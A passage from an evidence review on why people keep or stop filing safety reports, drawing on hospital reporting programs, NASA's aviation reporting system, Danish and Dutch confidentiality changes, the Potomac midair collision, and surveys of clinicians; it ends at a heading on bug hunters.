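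A hospital in Iowa offers better evidence on repeat reporting. Its resident physicians had complained that they never heard what happened to their reports. The hospital began reviewing every resident's report at a monthly meeting, then emailing each reporter about what it was doing. Craig, Smith and Shaeffer (2024), in *Improving Resident Physician Participation in Reporting Patient Safety and Quality Concerns*, counted 29 reports from 24 residents in the year before the program and 136 from 75 residents in its second year. Reports beyond each resident's first in a year therefore rose from 5 to 61.

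In the second year, the hospital also required first-year residents to file one report each. This requirement accounts for many of the residents' first reports, but not for their later ones, which were voluntary. The number of more senior residents who reported also rose, from 14 to 37, although they had no such requirement. Craig and colleagues had no comparison hospital, and their baseline year began in July 2020, when the pandemic may have kept reporting unusually low.

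Residents at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia went from 15 patient safety reports a month to 29, and the increase held for nine months after the last new measure. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents* (Herchline, Rojas and colleagues, 2022) describes the program's tip sheets, regular conference about safety events, thank-you messages from senior staff and escape-room exercise. The figure of 29 comes from a control chart, a graph that resets its average after a sustained run of higher months. The paper also lists 285 reports over the 13 months from the start of the program, or about 22 a month, so the overall gain was closer to 40% than to a doubling. Those 13 months include the spring of 2020, when the hospital briefly took residents off clinical work.

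Most of the increase came from people who reported more than once. The number of residents who filed at least one report rose from 76 to 102, while the number of reports after each resident's first rose from 115 to 183. Reporters received thank-you messages, but Herchline and colleagues did not track what the hospital changed because of the reports. This is some evidence that recognition can help maintain reporting even without news of the outcome.

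Jansma, Wagner and colleagues studied a Dutch hospital where a three-month course taught residents to notice and analyze incidents (*Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, 2011). Residents filed 19 reports in the eight months before the first course began and 44 in the eight months after, and the increase lasted for another eight months. At a comparison hospital, the counts for the same three periods were 10, 7 and 0. In questionnaires, residents who had reported before the course said they now reported more, but the number who reported at all did not rise. Almost everyone already thought that reporting harmful incidents was important, so persuading them of this would not have helped much.

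The longest follow-up comes from Wales. In April 2014, the health service there set family practices a target of one drug-reaction report a year for every 2,000 patients, and gave health boards quarterly figures comparing their performance. Deslandes and colleagues found that family doctors' reports rose from 271 a year to 665 in the first year and 870 in the second. That was a 221% increase over two years, compared with 37% in England, which had no such target. Reports in Wales kept rising for three more years before falling slightly in 2019–20.

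Two of the seven Welsh health boards also paid practices for reporting. One started paying only in the second year. Its reports fell from 42 to 26 under the target alone, then rose to 202 once payments began. This is good evidence that payment helped there, but reports also rose by 149% in the five boards that never paid. When one board later stopped paying, the national total continued to grow, though that board's own reports could still have fallen. The small fall in 2019–20 came as the other board stopped paying and the pandemic began.

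In a much older scheme at the Royal Liverpool Hospital, a pharmacist and a clinical pharmacologist inspected new drug-reaction reports every week. *Adverse drug reactions* (1989) gives totals of 14 reports in 1984, before the scheme took effect, and 76, 102 and 94 in the next three years.

### Whether routines explain the difference

| Program | Before | Early result | Last result | Routine that continued |
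|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, course credits | 224 a year | 767 | 249 in the next year | None |
| Israel, pediatric campaign | 0 | 15.3 a month | 0 in months 7–12 after it ended | None |
| Northern Portugal, first workshops | 24 a year | 257 | 68 in the second year | None |
| Germany, training session | 5.5 a month | 20.8 | 6.5 in months 17–20 | Payment, phone calls, newsletters |
| Netherlands, safety course | 19 in eight months | 44 | Stable for eight more months | None described |
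| California residents | 0.6 a month | 12.3 | Held for six months | Replies, monthly target |
| Philadelphia residents | 15 a month | 29 | Held for nine months | Conference, thank-you messages |
| Iowa residents | 29 a year | Not given | 136 in the second year | Monthly review, replies |
| Liverpool hospital | 14 a year | 76 | 94 in the third year | Weekly review |
| Wales, national target | 271 a year | 665 | 870 in the second year, then further rises | Target, quarterly figures |

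Most of the programs that kept their gains had made something a regular part of the work schedule, while most of those that faded had stopped. The Welsh course and the Israeli campaigns show what happens after an effort ends, but the Iowa program and the Welsh target show only what happens while it continues. Nobody stopped the replies in Iowa to see whether residents would keep reporting, so the success of these continuing programs is evidence that routines can keep working, but little evidence about whether people would keep reporting without them.

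Only the California and Iowa hospitals told individual reporters what had happened to their reports. The Welsh figures compared organizations, which creates pressure to report but doesn't give anyone a reply. "Regular attention" describes what these programs shared better than "feedback closure" does. Replies probably add something, given the Iowa residents' complaints and the increase in further reports, but these studies can't show how much.

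The German and Dutch results don't fit the pattern. The German doctors kept getting phone calls and payments, but their reporting still fell back. The calls also asked for missing details, so they may have felt more like extra work than an answer. Even so, the result counts against the idea that any regular reply is enough. The Dutch increase lasted after the course ended, even though the course included no routine replies. Residents who hadn't taken the course also reported more, so something wider may have changed at that hospital, such as what colleagues expected of one another.

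A routine can bring in many reports when it takes most of the work away from the reporter. In Portugal, staff from the drug-safety center regularly visited three allergy departments and filled in the forms with the doctors. They collected 204 reports in the first year and 117 in the second, at a cost of about €2 each. Like the example of the ward pharmacist in the review by Shalviri and colleagues, this is better evidence about how to collect failures than about how to keep volunteers engaged.

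### Other explanations

Short follow-up is the most serious problem. The German program would have looked like a lasting success if the researchers had stopped tracking it after 16 months. Follow-up was shorter than that in California (six months) and Philadelphia (nine months), so neither program has shown that its gain lasts. The Dutch hospital's follow-up was also only 16 months. The problem is smaller for the Iowa program, and very small for the Liverpool scheme and the Welsh target, whose gains lasted for years.

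Targets could explain part of the difference. The California hospital set a target of 13 reports a month, told residents to file at least four a year each and showed the running total to its board. Every month in the final phase had at least 13 reports, so some residents may have been reporting to meet the target. In Wales, the share of family doctors' reports that concerned serious reactions fell from 41% to 33% over two years, which is consistent with people filing some reports to reach a target. The number of reports of serious reactions still rose from 111 to 286, so the target also brought in useful information. Targets can't explain the Dutch result, and senior residents in Iowa had no quota.

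Staff turnover weakens the effect of one-off training, because people who took the course leave and their replacements never had it. Turnover can't explain the decline in Germany, where the researchers followed the same 38 doctors throughout, and the Israeli declines were probably too fast for it to be the main cause. American pediatric residents typically train for three years, so about a third of them are new each summer. Sustaining a gain through several intakes is therefore harder than sustaining it in a stable group. Philadelphia's count ended in August 2020, only weeks after a new class arrived.

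The American results are less certain than the Welsh or Dutch ones because they have no control group. The national body that accredits residency programs has pressed hospitals to involve residents in safety reporting, so reporting might have increased somewhat anyway. Hospitals also tend to start these projects when reporting is unusually low, and low numbers often recover without intervention. Teams whose gains collapsed probably have less reason to publish, which would make routines look more reliable than they are.

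From January 2008, the Dutch government required every hospital to introduce a safety management system, which could have raised reporting in the middle of the study. The Dutch comparison hospital faced the same rule, but its reports fell to zero, which makes that explanation less likely. However, the new systems emphasized reporting within departments, so staff there may have reported some incidents through local channels that the researchers didn't count.

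The kind of reporter doesn't fully explain why some programs faded and others lasted. Most of the fading programs asked doctors and nurses about drug reactions, while most of the lasting ones asked residents about any safety problem, which they probably see more often. But the Welsh target and the Liverpool scheme both lasted, and both were about drug reactions. Comparing the one-year Welsh course with the permanent Welsh target is especially useful because both involved family doctors and the same national reporting scheme, although they were 14 years apart.

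### How long to keep counting

The Portuguese workshops give a rough idea of how long a follow-up needs to be. The places that hosted them had averaged 30 reports a year, and they exceeded that average by 227 reports in the first year and 38 in the second. If this gain shrank by the same proportion each month, it halved about every four and a half months. About 40% of it would remain after six months, which could easily look like a lasting improvement, but less than 3% would remain after two years.

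Two years of follow-up after the last active measure is therefore a reasonable minimum for claiming that a one-off campaign has a lasting effect. Follow-up should start when the reminders, visits and payments stop, since starting at the launch counts months when the campaign was still running. The German decline is a reason to report results for periods of a few months, because a two-year average would have hidden it. A comparison group also needs to be followed for the whole period. Where staff turn over on a known cycle, follow-up should cover a full cycle, which is about three years for American pediatric residents.

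When a program has no plans to end its reminders or replies, two years of steady reporting shows only that the routine still works. To find out whether people would keep reporting without it, the program could stop the reminders or replies for a randomly chosen half of its reporters and follow both halves for another two years. Linking each person's reports would show whether the same people were still filing or new reporters were replacing those who had stopped.

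## Changes in immunity and confidentiality: evidence from aviation

Doctors who report a drug reaction seldom incriminate themselves, but a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude may be admitting to an offense. Aviation therefore offers better evidence than drug-safety campaigns about how fear of punishment affects reporting. Nobody has randomly assigned pilots to receive immunity, so the evidence comes from counting reports before and after governments changed the rules, and after events that made pilots and controllers doubt that they could report safely.

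### From the regulator to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend them, opened its own reporting program in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Linda Connell, who directed NASA's later reporting system until 2018, told AOPA that the airline pilots' union had objected to sending reports to the FAA. The union wanted them to go to NASA, which already employed researchers on human error and had no power to punish pilots. NASA began taking reports in April 1976. It received about 400 a month at first, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

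The contrast is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing who received the reports. James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on strong immunity at the same time, so pilots got a safer recipient and a firmer promise of immunity together. The count of zero also comes from an account written more than forty years later. Even so, a slow start is unlikely to explain six months without a single report from the whole country.

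NASA's independence from the FAA is limited. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the FAA funds the system and grants the immunity, while NASA receives the reports, removes the names and passes on the lessons. The FAA never learns who reported, but it could weaken the system by withdrawing the funding or the immunity.

### What happens to a report

A pilot can file a report online or by post, and some airlines forward reports from their own safety programs. NASA stamps each report with the date and time. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. If it describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they may alert an organization that can fix it, leaving out identifying details.

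Analysts then combine reports of the same event and choose which ones deserve a full analysis. Only about 7% of reports reach the public database, according to AOPA. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter, but this has to happen before the next step, when NASA removes everything that identifies the person. The top of the form, called the ID strip, carries the reporter's name and address and a date stamp. NASA returns it to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. After a final check, the analyzed report enters the database and NASA destroys the original.

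A report to NASA is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. While analysts still have the reporter's name, they can ask what the altimeter showed or which chart the crew was using. Once they return the identification strip, they can't ask anything else or tell the reporter that an airport has repainted a taxiway. A purely anonymous report never allows questions or feedback unless the system offers something like a case number and a private mailbox, and even then the reporter has to come back to check it.

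A pilot learns from the strip only that the report arrived, which is the first part of feedback closure. For the rest, NASA relies on a monthly bulletin, CALLBACK, rather than individual replies. It has printed excerpts from reports and their lessons since 1979, and more than 33,200 people received it by email in 2023. A few pilots will recognize their own reports there, but most will never learn what became of theirs.

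Some alerts do lead to changes. After a 2023 alert, the Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged a correction. But NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and alerts are rare. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), or about one alert for every 250 reports.

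Destroying the names also prevents NASA from measuring repeat reporting.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA's current policy, which NASA reprints in its briefing, still allows the FAA to find that a pilot broke a rule. But the FAA will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked qualifications or competence.
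- The FAA had not found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The third condition is often misunderstood. It denies the waiver to anyone the FAA has found in violation within the past five years, but it doesn't limit how often people may file. A pilot could send NASA a report every week and stay protected, as long as the FAA had not found a violation. Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, describes the immunity as something that a person can use only once every five years. This is roughly right in practice, because using the immunity means that the FAA has found a violation, which rules out another waiver for five years.

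A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The FAA can still act on what it learns from radar or a controller. If it does, the pilot shows the returned strip to prove they filed the report on time.

Under the original terms, which lasted until 1979, a prompt report generally protected the reporter from any disciplinary action, except in cases of crimes and accidents. The FAA then limited the protection to inadvertent violations and kept the right to record a finding, so a reporter can now avoid the penalty but still have a violation on record. A fall in reporting after this change would have been good evidence for the value of immunity, but NASA's published monthly chart begins in January 1981, too late to show whether one occurred. The long rise in reporting since then suggests that the narrower protection was still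 enough to sustain it.

### A report as insurance

In the simple model of the reporter's decision, fear of punishment counts against reporting, and immunity can at most remove that fear. NASA's system goes further by making punishment less likely for pilots who report than for those who stay silent. Suppose a pilot has broken a rule, the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out by some other route, and a suspension would be a loss of 400 on the model's scale. Filing a report removes an expected loss of 0.05 × 400 = 20. This is twice the effort of filing, which is 10, so the pilot files even if certain that nobody will use the report.

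Unanswered reports don't weaken this motive, because it doesn't depend on p, the reporter's estimate of the chance that the report gets used. This helps explain how a system that almost never tells people the outcome can keep receiving reports for fifty years.

Because pilots file reports partly as insurance against penalties, the number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. If the FAA pursued more minor violations, or just sent pilots more warning letters, that insurance would seem more valuable, and cautious pilots would have a reason to report trivial slips even if flying were no more dangerous than before. NASA's advice to pilots, "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!", does little to discourage such reports.

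Still, many people report without needing any protection. AOPA says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions. That share of the 94,302 reports from 2017 is almost 40,000, about eight times as many as NASA received in total in a typical early year. Reports that people file to protect themselves can be useful too. A pilot who reports misreading a chart because he fears a suspension still reveals that the chart is easy to misread.

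### Fifty years of volume

By its anniversary in April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. The table draws on NASA's briefing and three issues of its bulletin, including *What Would You Have Done* for the 2005 figures and *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) for those from the latest month.

| Period | Reports a month |
|---|---|
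| First years of the program | About 400 |
| May 2005 | 3,478 |
| 2014 average | 7,508 |
| 2019 average | 8,990 |
| 2020 average | 5,471 |
| 2023 average | 8,841 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |
| June 2026 | 11,992 |

Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the airline fleet, although the immunity rule stayed the same. The total therefore depends heavily on the amount of flying. It also depends on new routes into the system. Controllers sent NASA 42 reports in May 2005 and 432 in June 2026, a tenfold rise while the total roughly tripled. Between those dates, the FAA gave controllers their own reporting program, which can pass their reports on to NASA. Two months are weak evidence, but some of the growth probably reflects automatic forwarding rather than greater trust in NASA.

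In May 2025 a government notice raised fears for the system's future that now look mistaken. NASA Watch's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2025) took the notice as a sign that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was debating whether to keep the system. Dyer urged pilots to send supportive comments. The notice had asked whether the reports were of practical use, but this is standard wording, and NASA (2025) had headed it as a renewal of information collection. NASA told the website two days later that the renewal was routine. Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, reported that the pilots' association had heard the same, and noted that federal law usually requires such a review at least every three years. The system was still running in June 2026, when it received almost 12,000 reports.

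### Denmark loses confidentiality and restores it

Reporting of aviation incidents in Denmark fell after the country's aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports in 1997 under the freedom of information act. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

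Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. From August of that year, pilots, controllers and others had to report safety problems, the aviation authority could not disclose their reports, and prosecutors could not use a report against the person who filed it. The law also made breaching this confidentiality an offense, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary.

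Denmark presented the results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a conference of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Over two years, reports of operational problems on flights had risen by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Around 870 of these concerned air traffic control, and many described types of events that nobody had reported before. The average from 2001 to early 2007 was still about 3,700 a year, so reporting did not fall off quickly the way it did after many hospital campaigns.

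Much of the 75% rise in flight reports may have been a recovery from the earlier fall. If reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them to only 88% of that level. This comparison is rough because the published figures don't include the level just before the law, and the 1998 figure may cover a different mix of reports. The air traffic reports are clearer evidence of a gain.

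It's also hard to attribute that gain to immunity. The same law introduced a duty to report, new forms and new categories, and the authority began publishing annual summaries of the reports and its responses. A duty can increase reporting even if people feel no safer, particularly when radar or another witness might reveal what they failed to report. It has less effect when only one pilot noticed the problem.

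The forced disclosure of 1997 is a better test because it removed confidentiality without introducing a new duty or form. Denmark had only a little over 6,000 license holders, so many of the missing reports would probably have come from people or airlines that had reported before. Fear can therefore stop existing reporters as well as deter new ones.

### Dutch controllers in court

In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility when its crew saw another airliner being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Prosecutors later charged three controllers, and the Dutch air traffic agency said that controllers' incident reports then fell by half. The reporting rules had not changed, but controllers had new evidence that a mistake could get them prosecuted.

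The agency employed the accused controllers, so it was not a neutral source for this figure. Reports could also have fallen because there were fewer incidents, though it seems unlikely that incidents suddenly halved. The agency could not have prevented the prosecution by promising its staff immunity, just as a company that offers AI researchers a safe harbor cannot bind prosecutors. The Danish guarantee was stronger because parliament wrote it into law. A later Dutch proposal would have copied it and set up a separate body, modeled on NASA's system, to collect and analyze the reports.

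Neither country's figures include a comparison group. Counts from Sweden or Norway for the same years would have shown whether reporting was falling across the region. But reports halved after publicity in one case and after a prosecution in the other, which makes it quite likely that a loss of trust reduces reporting substantially. The evidence that new immunity raises reporting above its normal level is weaker, because the Danish and American governments changed so much else at the same time.

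### Whether immunity makes people careless

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out economists' standard argument for treating people leniently when they confess. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10,000 and the regulator catches one offender in ten, so each offender expects to lose $1,000. If the regulator lets offenders confess and pay slightly less than $1,000, they will confess because it costs less than waiting, and breaking the rule will still cost almost as much as before.

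Of 100 offenders, the regulator used to catch 10 and collect $100,000. It now hears from all 100, collects nearly the same amount, and doesn't need to investigate people who have confessed. Offenders also trade a chance of a large fine for a small certain payment, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. The scheme works only if the regulator keeps catching a tenth of those who stay silent, because otherwise silence would again cost less than confessing.

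Aviation immunity differs from this scheme because it imposes no penalty on pilots who confess, so nothing appears to deter a pilot who intends to report any violation. NASA also never tells the FAA who confessed, so the FAA doesn't save the cost of investigating. On this theory, full immunity is too generous unless the reports are valuable enough to make up for weaker deterrence.

The FAA's conditions address much of this objection. Deliberate violations, which are the easiest to deter, get no protection. If the FAA finds a violation and waives the penalty, the pilot has no protection for another one in the next five years, so the first violation still has a consequence. Pilots also have a reason to be careful that most tax evaders lack, since they could be injured in an accident.

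A weaker form of the objection still holds. People don't misread a chart on purpose, but they do choose how carefully to read it, and immunity slightly reduces the consequences of rushing. If immunity made violations 10% more common, the lessons from reports would have to prevent just over 9% of the harm to offset the increase, because 1.10 × 0.91 is about 1. Neither percentage can be calculated from the number of reports.

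Danish figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it shouldn't, show why report counts are hard to interpret. The Danish aviation authority ran a campaign against incursions in autumn 2002. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. Christensen presented this as a gradual improvement. That may be right, but the early rise could mean that pilots had learned to report incursions, and the later fall could be partly due to pilots losing interest in reporting them.

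### Controllers' warnings before the Washington collision

The FAA's own program for controllers, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), began in 2008. As in the arrangement that had failed in 1975, people reported their own mistakes to an agency that could punish them, but now the union was part of the committee that reviews each report, alongside management and safety oversight. The committee accepts a report only if it is timely and detailed, any violation was inadvertent and not grossly negligent, and the event doesn't appear to involve crime, substance abuse or intentional falsification. The FAA cannot use an accepted report as the basis for discipline.

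Controllers did use the program, filing 520 reports related to Washington's Reagan National Airport between January 2011 and August 2023, or about 40 a year. That count comes from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the collision between an Army helicopter and a regional airliner near the airport on January 29, 2025. The collision killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators searched several reporting systems for earlier close calls between airplanes and helicopters in the area.

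| System | Who reports | Period | Close calls reported | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline safety programs (ASAP) | Pilots, voluntarily | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| ATSAP | Controllers, voluntarily | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers, by rule | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| NASA | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
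| Army near-miss system | Army personnel, voluntarily | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Several of these reports may describe the same event, but the NTSB concluded that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year in the four years before the crash. Some reports described problems that investigators later found for themselves, including helicopters above their altitude limits and one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below the plane on approach and suggested better separation. The Army's empty record shows that a lack of reports does not mean flights are safe. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026), who led the investigation's safety data group, listed limited participation in voluntary reporting among the Army's weaknesses.

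Radar data showed an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two of the helicopter routes, or about 67 a year. The 18 reported close calls equal about 27% of that, but this is not a true reporting rate, because pilots may not have noticed the other aircraft, or may have had it in sight and considered the distance safe.

More reports might have helped, but the larger failure was how the FAA handled the warnings it had. After a near miss in 2013, a working group at the airport's control tower proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route beside the airport, and made further recommendations in later years. The FAA did not adopt any of these proposals, and members recalled getting no feedback from senior management about why. The group also asked for warning "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for movement on the ground. That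 reply technically counts as feedback closure because it gave a reason, but it did not address the danger that the controllers had pointed out.

A similar failure may have preceded the 1974 crash that led to NASA's system. AOPA writes that United Airlines had told the FAA its crews found approach instructions confusing, and that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. But NASA describes United as having shared its earlier incident only within the company.

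Confidentiality made the Washington warnings harder to connect. The airline and controller programs protect their reports so closely that even the investigators received only summaries without names. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events and publish a database of close encounters. But the FAA's air traffic branch had access to most of the systems, so confidentiality can't explain why the FAA missed the pattern. Officials acknowledged that they had overlooked the signs.

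Legal protection did not remove all fear, either. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using ATSAP. But some staff in the FAA's air traffic branch feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. She described harassment for opposing unsafe practices and said events had gone unreported even when the rules required a report. ATSAP prevents the FAA from basing discipline on a report, but it can do little to stop a manager from making someone's working life unpleasant.

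The NTSB's counts cover whole periods rather than single years, so they don't show whether the lack of action made controllers report less. Some people clearly do keep reporting. In NASA's August 2026 bulletin, a controller describes an airplane crossing the path of a jet on its way into Teterboro, New Jersey, and pleads for a change to the approach, writing that "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." NASA does not verify the reports it prints, but this one is good evidence of what the controller believed.

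The simple model can explain such persistence if the stakes are high enough. If filing a report takes an effort of 10 and has only a 1 in 20 chance of leading to action, a person still files when a fix is worth more than 200 to them. A controller who expects a fatal collision values a fix far more than that, but one who has noticed a slightly confusing chart does not. A system that rarely acts on reports may therefore keep receiving the most desperate ones but lose the minor ones that could have given earlier warning.

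## What reporters say in surveys and interviews

Report counts can show that people have stopped reporting, but finding out why requires asking them. Their answers depend on whether they have reported before. Only people who have reported before can resent getting no response, and those who have filed several reports already know where to find the form.

### Why some people never start

The largest survey to compare the two groups is *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (Kurihara, Watari and colleagues, 2022). Doctors in their first two years of training answered it when they sat a national exam, and the analysis covers 5,810 of the 7,669 who took the exam.

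| Reason for not reporting | No report in the past year (3,086) | At least one report (2,724) |
|---|---|---|
| It takes time | 39.1% | 51.9% |
| Don't know what counts as reportable | 39.3% | 24.8% |
| Don't know the procedure | 28.9% | 5.6% |
| It is a mental burden | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Senior doctors tend not to report | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| No feedback | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| Fear of punishment | 6.9% | 5.5% |
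| Nothing will improve | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Residents who hadn't filed a report recently were five times as likely as recent reporters to say they didn't know the procedure. Filing a report teaches the procedure, so some of this gap would exist even if not knowing it deterred nobody. Recent reporters complained more than the other residents about missing feedback and lack of improvement, but far more of them complained about time than about either of these.

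Neither column isolates people who stopped reporting. Everyone in the second column had reported within the year. The first column could include a resident who reported once in the first year of training and then stopped, but it also includes 1,244 residents who had encountered no incident and could only guess what would discourage them from reporting.

Among the 1,283 residents in the survey who had encountered exactly two incidents, 44% reported neither, 29% reported one, and the rest reported at least two. If every resident had been equally likely to report any given incident, about 34% would have reported neither and 49% only one. Residents reported both or neither more often than that, which suggests a lasting difference between people who report and people who don't. The difference may come from their hospitals rather than from the residents themselves.

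A smaller Finnish survey of 132 pharmacists, doctors and nurses suggests the same. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues (2022) asked the 50 who had left suspected drug reactions unreported for their reasons. Of the 12 who had never filed a report, 10 said it wasn't clear how to report, compared with 2 of the 38 who had filed one before.

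Some people never look for the reporting form because they don't notice anything to report. Of the 55 Finnish respondents who had never reported, 43 implied that they had never noticed a suspected reaction. Sandberg and colleagues doubted this, given how experienced the staff were, and questioned their ability to recognize reactions. A survey that asks people why they didn't report will miss this problem, because they can't give a reason for not reporting something they didn't notice.

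Patients often don't know that they can report drug reactions. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* (Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies from 25 countries and found low awareness in most of them. In one Indian hospital, 82.9% of 1,389 patients didn't know that they could report a reaction themselves. Many patients in other countries assumed that their doctor would do it.

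### Why others give up

Interviews give a closer view of people who have stopped reporting. *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions* (Zakumumpa, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 42 health workers at 12 Ugandan health facilities and focus groups with 56 patients. Several workers said they had reported regularly early in their careers and then become discouraged. One had told the drug authority about patients who lost their libido on dolutegravir, a new HIV drug, and had seen no result. "After a while we quit reporting," the worker said.

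Zakumumpa and colleagues describe complaints about missing feedback as unanimous, but one worker they quote said replies came, but too late. After two months without an answer, this worker had already treated the patient and saw no reason to fill in another form. Prompt advice about the patient matters more to someone in that position than news of a regulatory decision.

Other workers had stopped reporting certain reactions because they now considered them common knowledge. This was also the most common reason in Finland, where 66% of those who had left reactions unreported chose it. Replies may do little to encourage people to report reactions they think are already known, unless the replies explain why the authority still needs to count them.

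Fear also affected what Ugandan workers put in their reports. The paper form has fields for the reporter's name, telephone number and workplace, and some workers left out the dose in case it exposed a prescribing mistake. A senior pharmacist confirmed that reviews had sometimes found such mistakes. Some patients played down side effects because they feared their clinic would move them from dolutegravir to a drug they thought weaker.

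Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues (2026) held 23 focus groups with 123 staff at three public hospitals in South Africa for *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*. One doctor said, "I filled in hundreds of PSIs [patient safety incidents], but nothing has happened." This doctor was still reporting the same problems as three years earlier, so people can keep reporting long after they lose faith in the system. Another doctor saw little point in reporting falls from broken beds that the hospital had no money to replace.

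A junior doctor said that some cases went to a patient safety meeting, but mostly senior doctors attended. So the hospital could believe it was giving feedback while the person who had filed the report heard nothing. Nurses also described formal warnings after patients developed pressure ulcers, and some staff preferred to write about incidents in the patient's notes. Pharmacists recorded minor errors in their own file and discussed them every quarter. These incidents would not appear in national counts, even though staff had noticed and recorded them.

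Some organizations lack the staff to reply. For *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* (2025), Mishali, Sheffer and Negev interviewed 31 people from Israeli healthcare institutions, device companies and the health ministry. A hospital risk manager said that the ministry answered very few reports, while a device company might offer to collect a faulty product within two hours. A ministry official agreed that thanking people and explaining what had happened would motivate them, but said the ministry didn't have the staff to do it. One company representative would have welcomed just hearing that a report was one of 800 like it worldwide. That would take little work, because the same message could go to all 800 reporters.

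A reply can also discourage people from reporting. An Israeli nurse described an angry phone call from her department head shortly after a night shift during which an incident occurred. The department head didn't ask what had happened, and the nurse later told her that such reactions deter staff from reporting.

Poor feedback is common in Britain too, according to *Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals* (Mahajan, Parpia and colleagues, 2025). Only about a fifth of the 73 staff surveyed at one hospital consistently heard back, and more than a quarter associated the system with complaints rather than learning. The survey's figures on how often staff report are unreliable, because 50 people said they had filed a report in the past year but the published breakdown by number of reports adds up to 61.

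### How many people want feedback

The share of clinicians who cite lack of feedback as a barrier to reporting incidents varies widely. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. Lack of feedback was the most common barrier for both groups, cited by 57.7% of doctors and 61.8% of nurses. In Japan, only 9.8% of all medical residents surveyed cited it.

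Part of this difference probably comes from the questions. The Australians rated their agreement with each of 19 possible reasons, so they could agree that feedback was poor without choosing it over other reasons. They also had more experience with reporting, since 89% of the nurses had filed at least one report.

A questionnaire can also miss a reason for not reporting if it doesn't ask about it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies. Lack of feedback came up as a reason in only 6 of them, while ignorance of what or how to report came up in 56. In those 6 studies, an average of 29% of respondents gave lack of feedback as a reason, so it may also matter to many people who were never asked about it.

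Davies, Pinchbeck and colleagues (2022) surveyed 260 British veterinary staff for *UK veterinary professionals’ perceptions and experiences of adverse drug reaction reporting*. Among those who had reported a drug reaction, 37.5% said that lack of feedback would influence a decision not to report, compared with 17.9% of those who had never reported. But 87.1% of non-reporters said that news of the action taken would make them more likely to report, compared with 73.2% of previous reporters.

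The second result is uncertain, because only 39 people had never reported and a gap that wide would arise by chance roughly one time in 15. Non-reporters were also much keener on a training event (82.0% against 46.9%), so they may have welcomed help of any kind. The two answers are compatible, because someone who has never had a report go unanswered can still like the idea of a reply. But previous reporters' complaints are better evidence about why people stop, because previous reporters have used the system.

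### What bug hunters complain about

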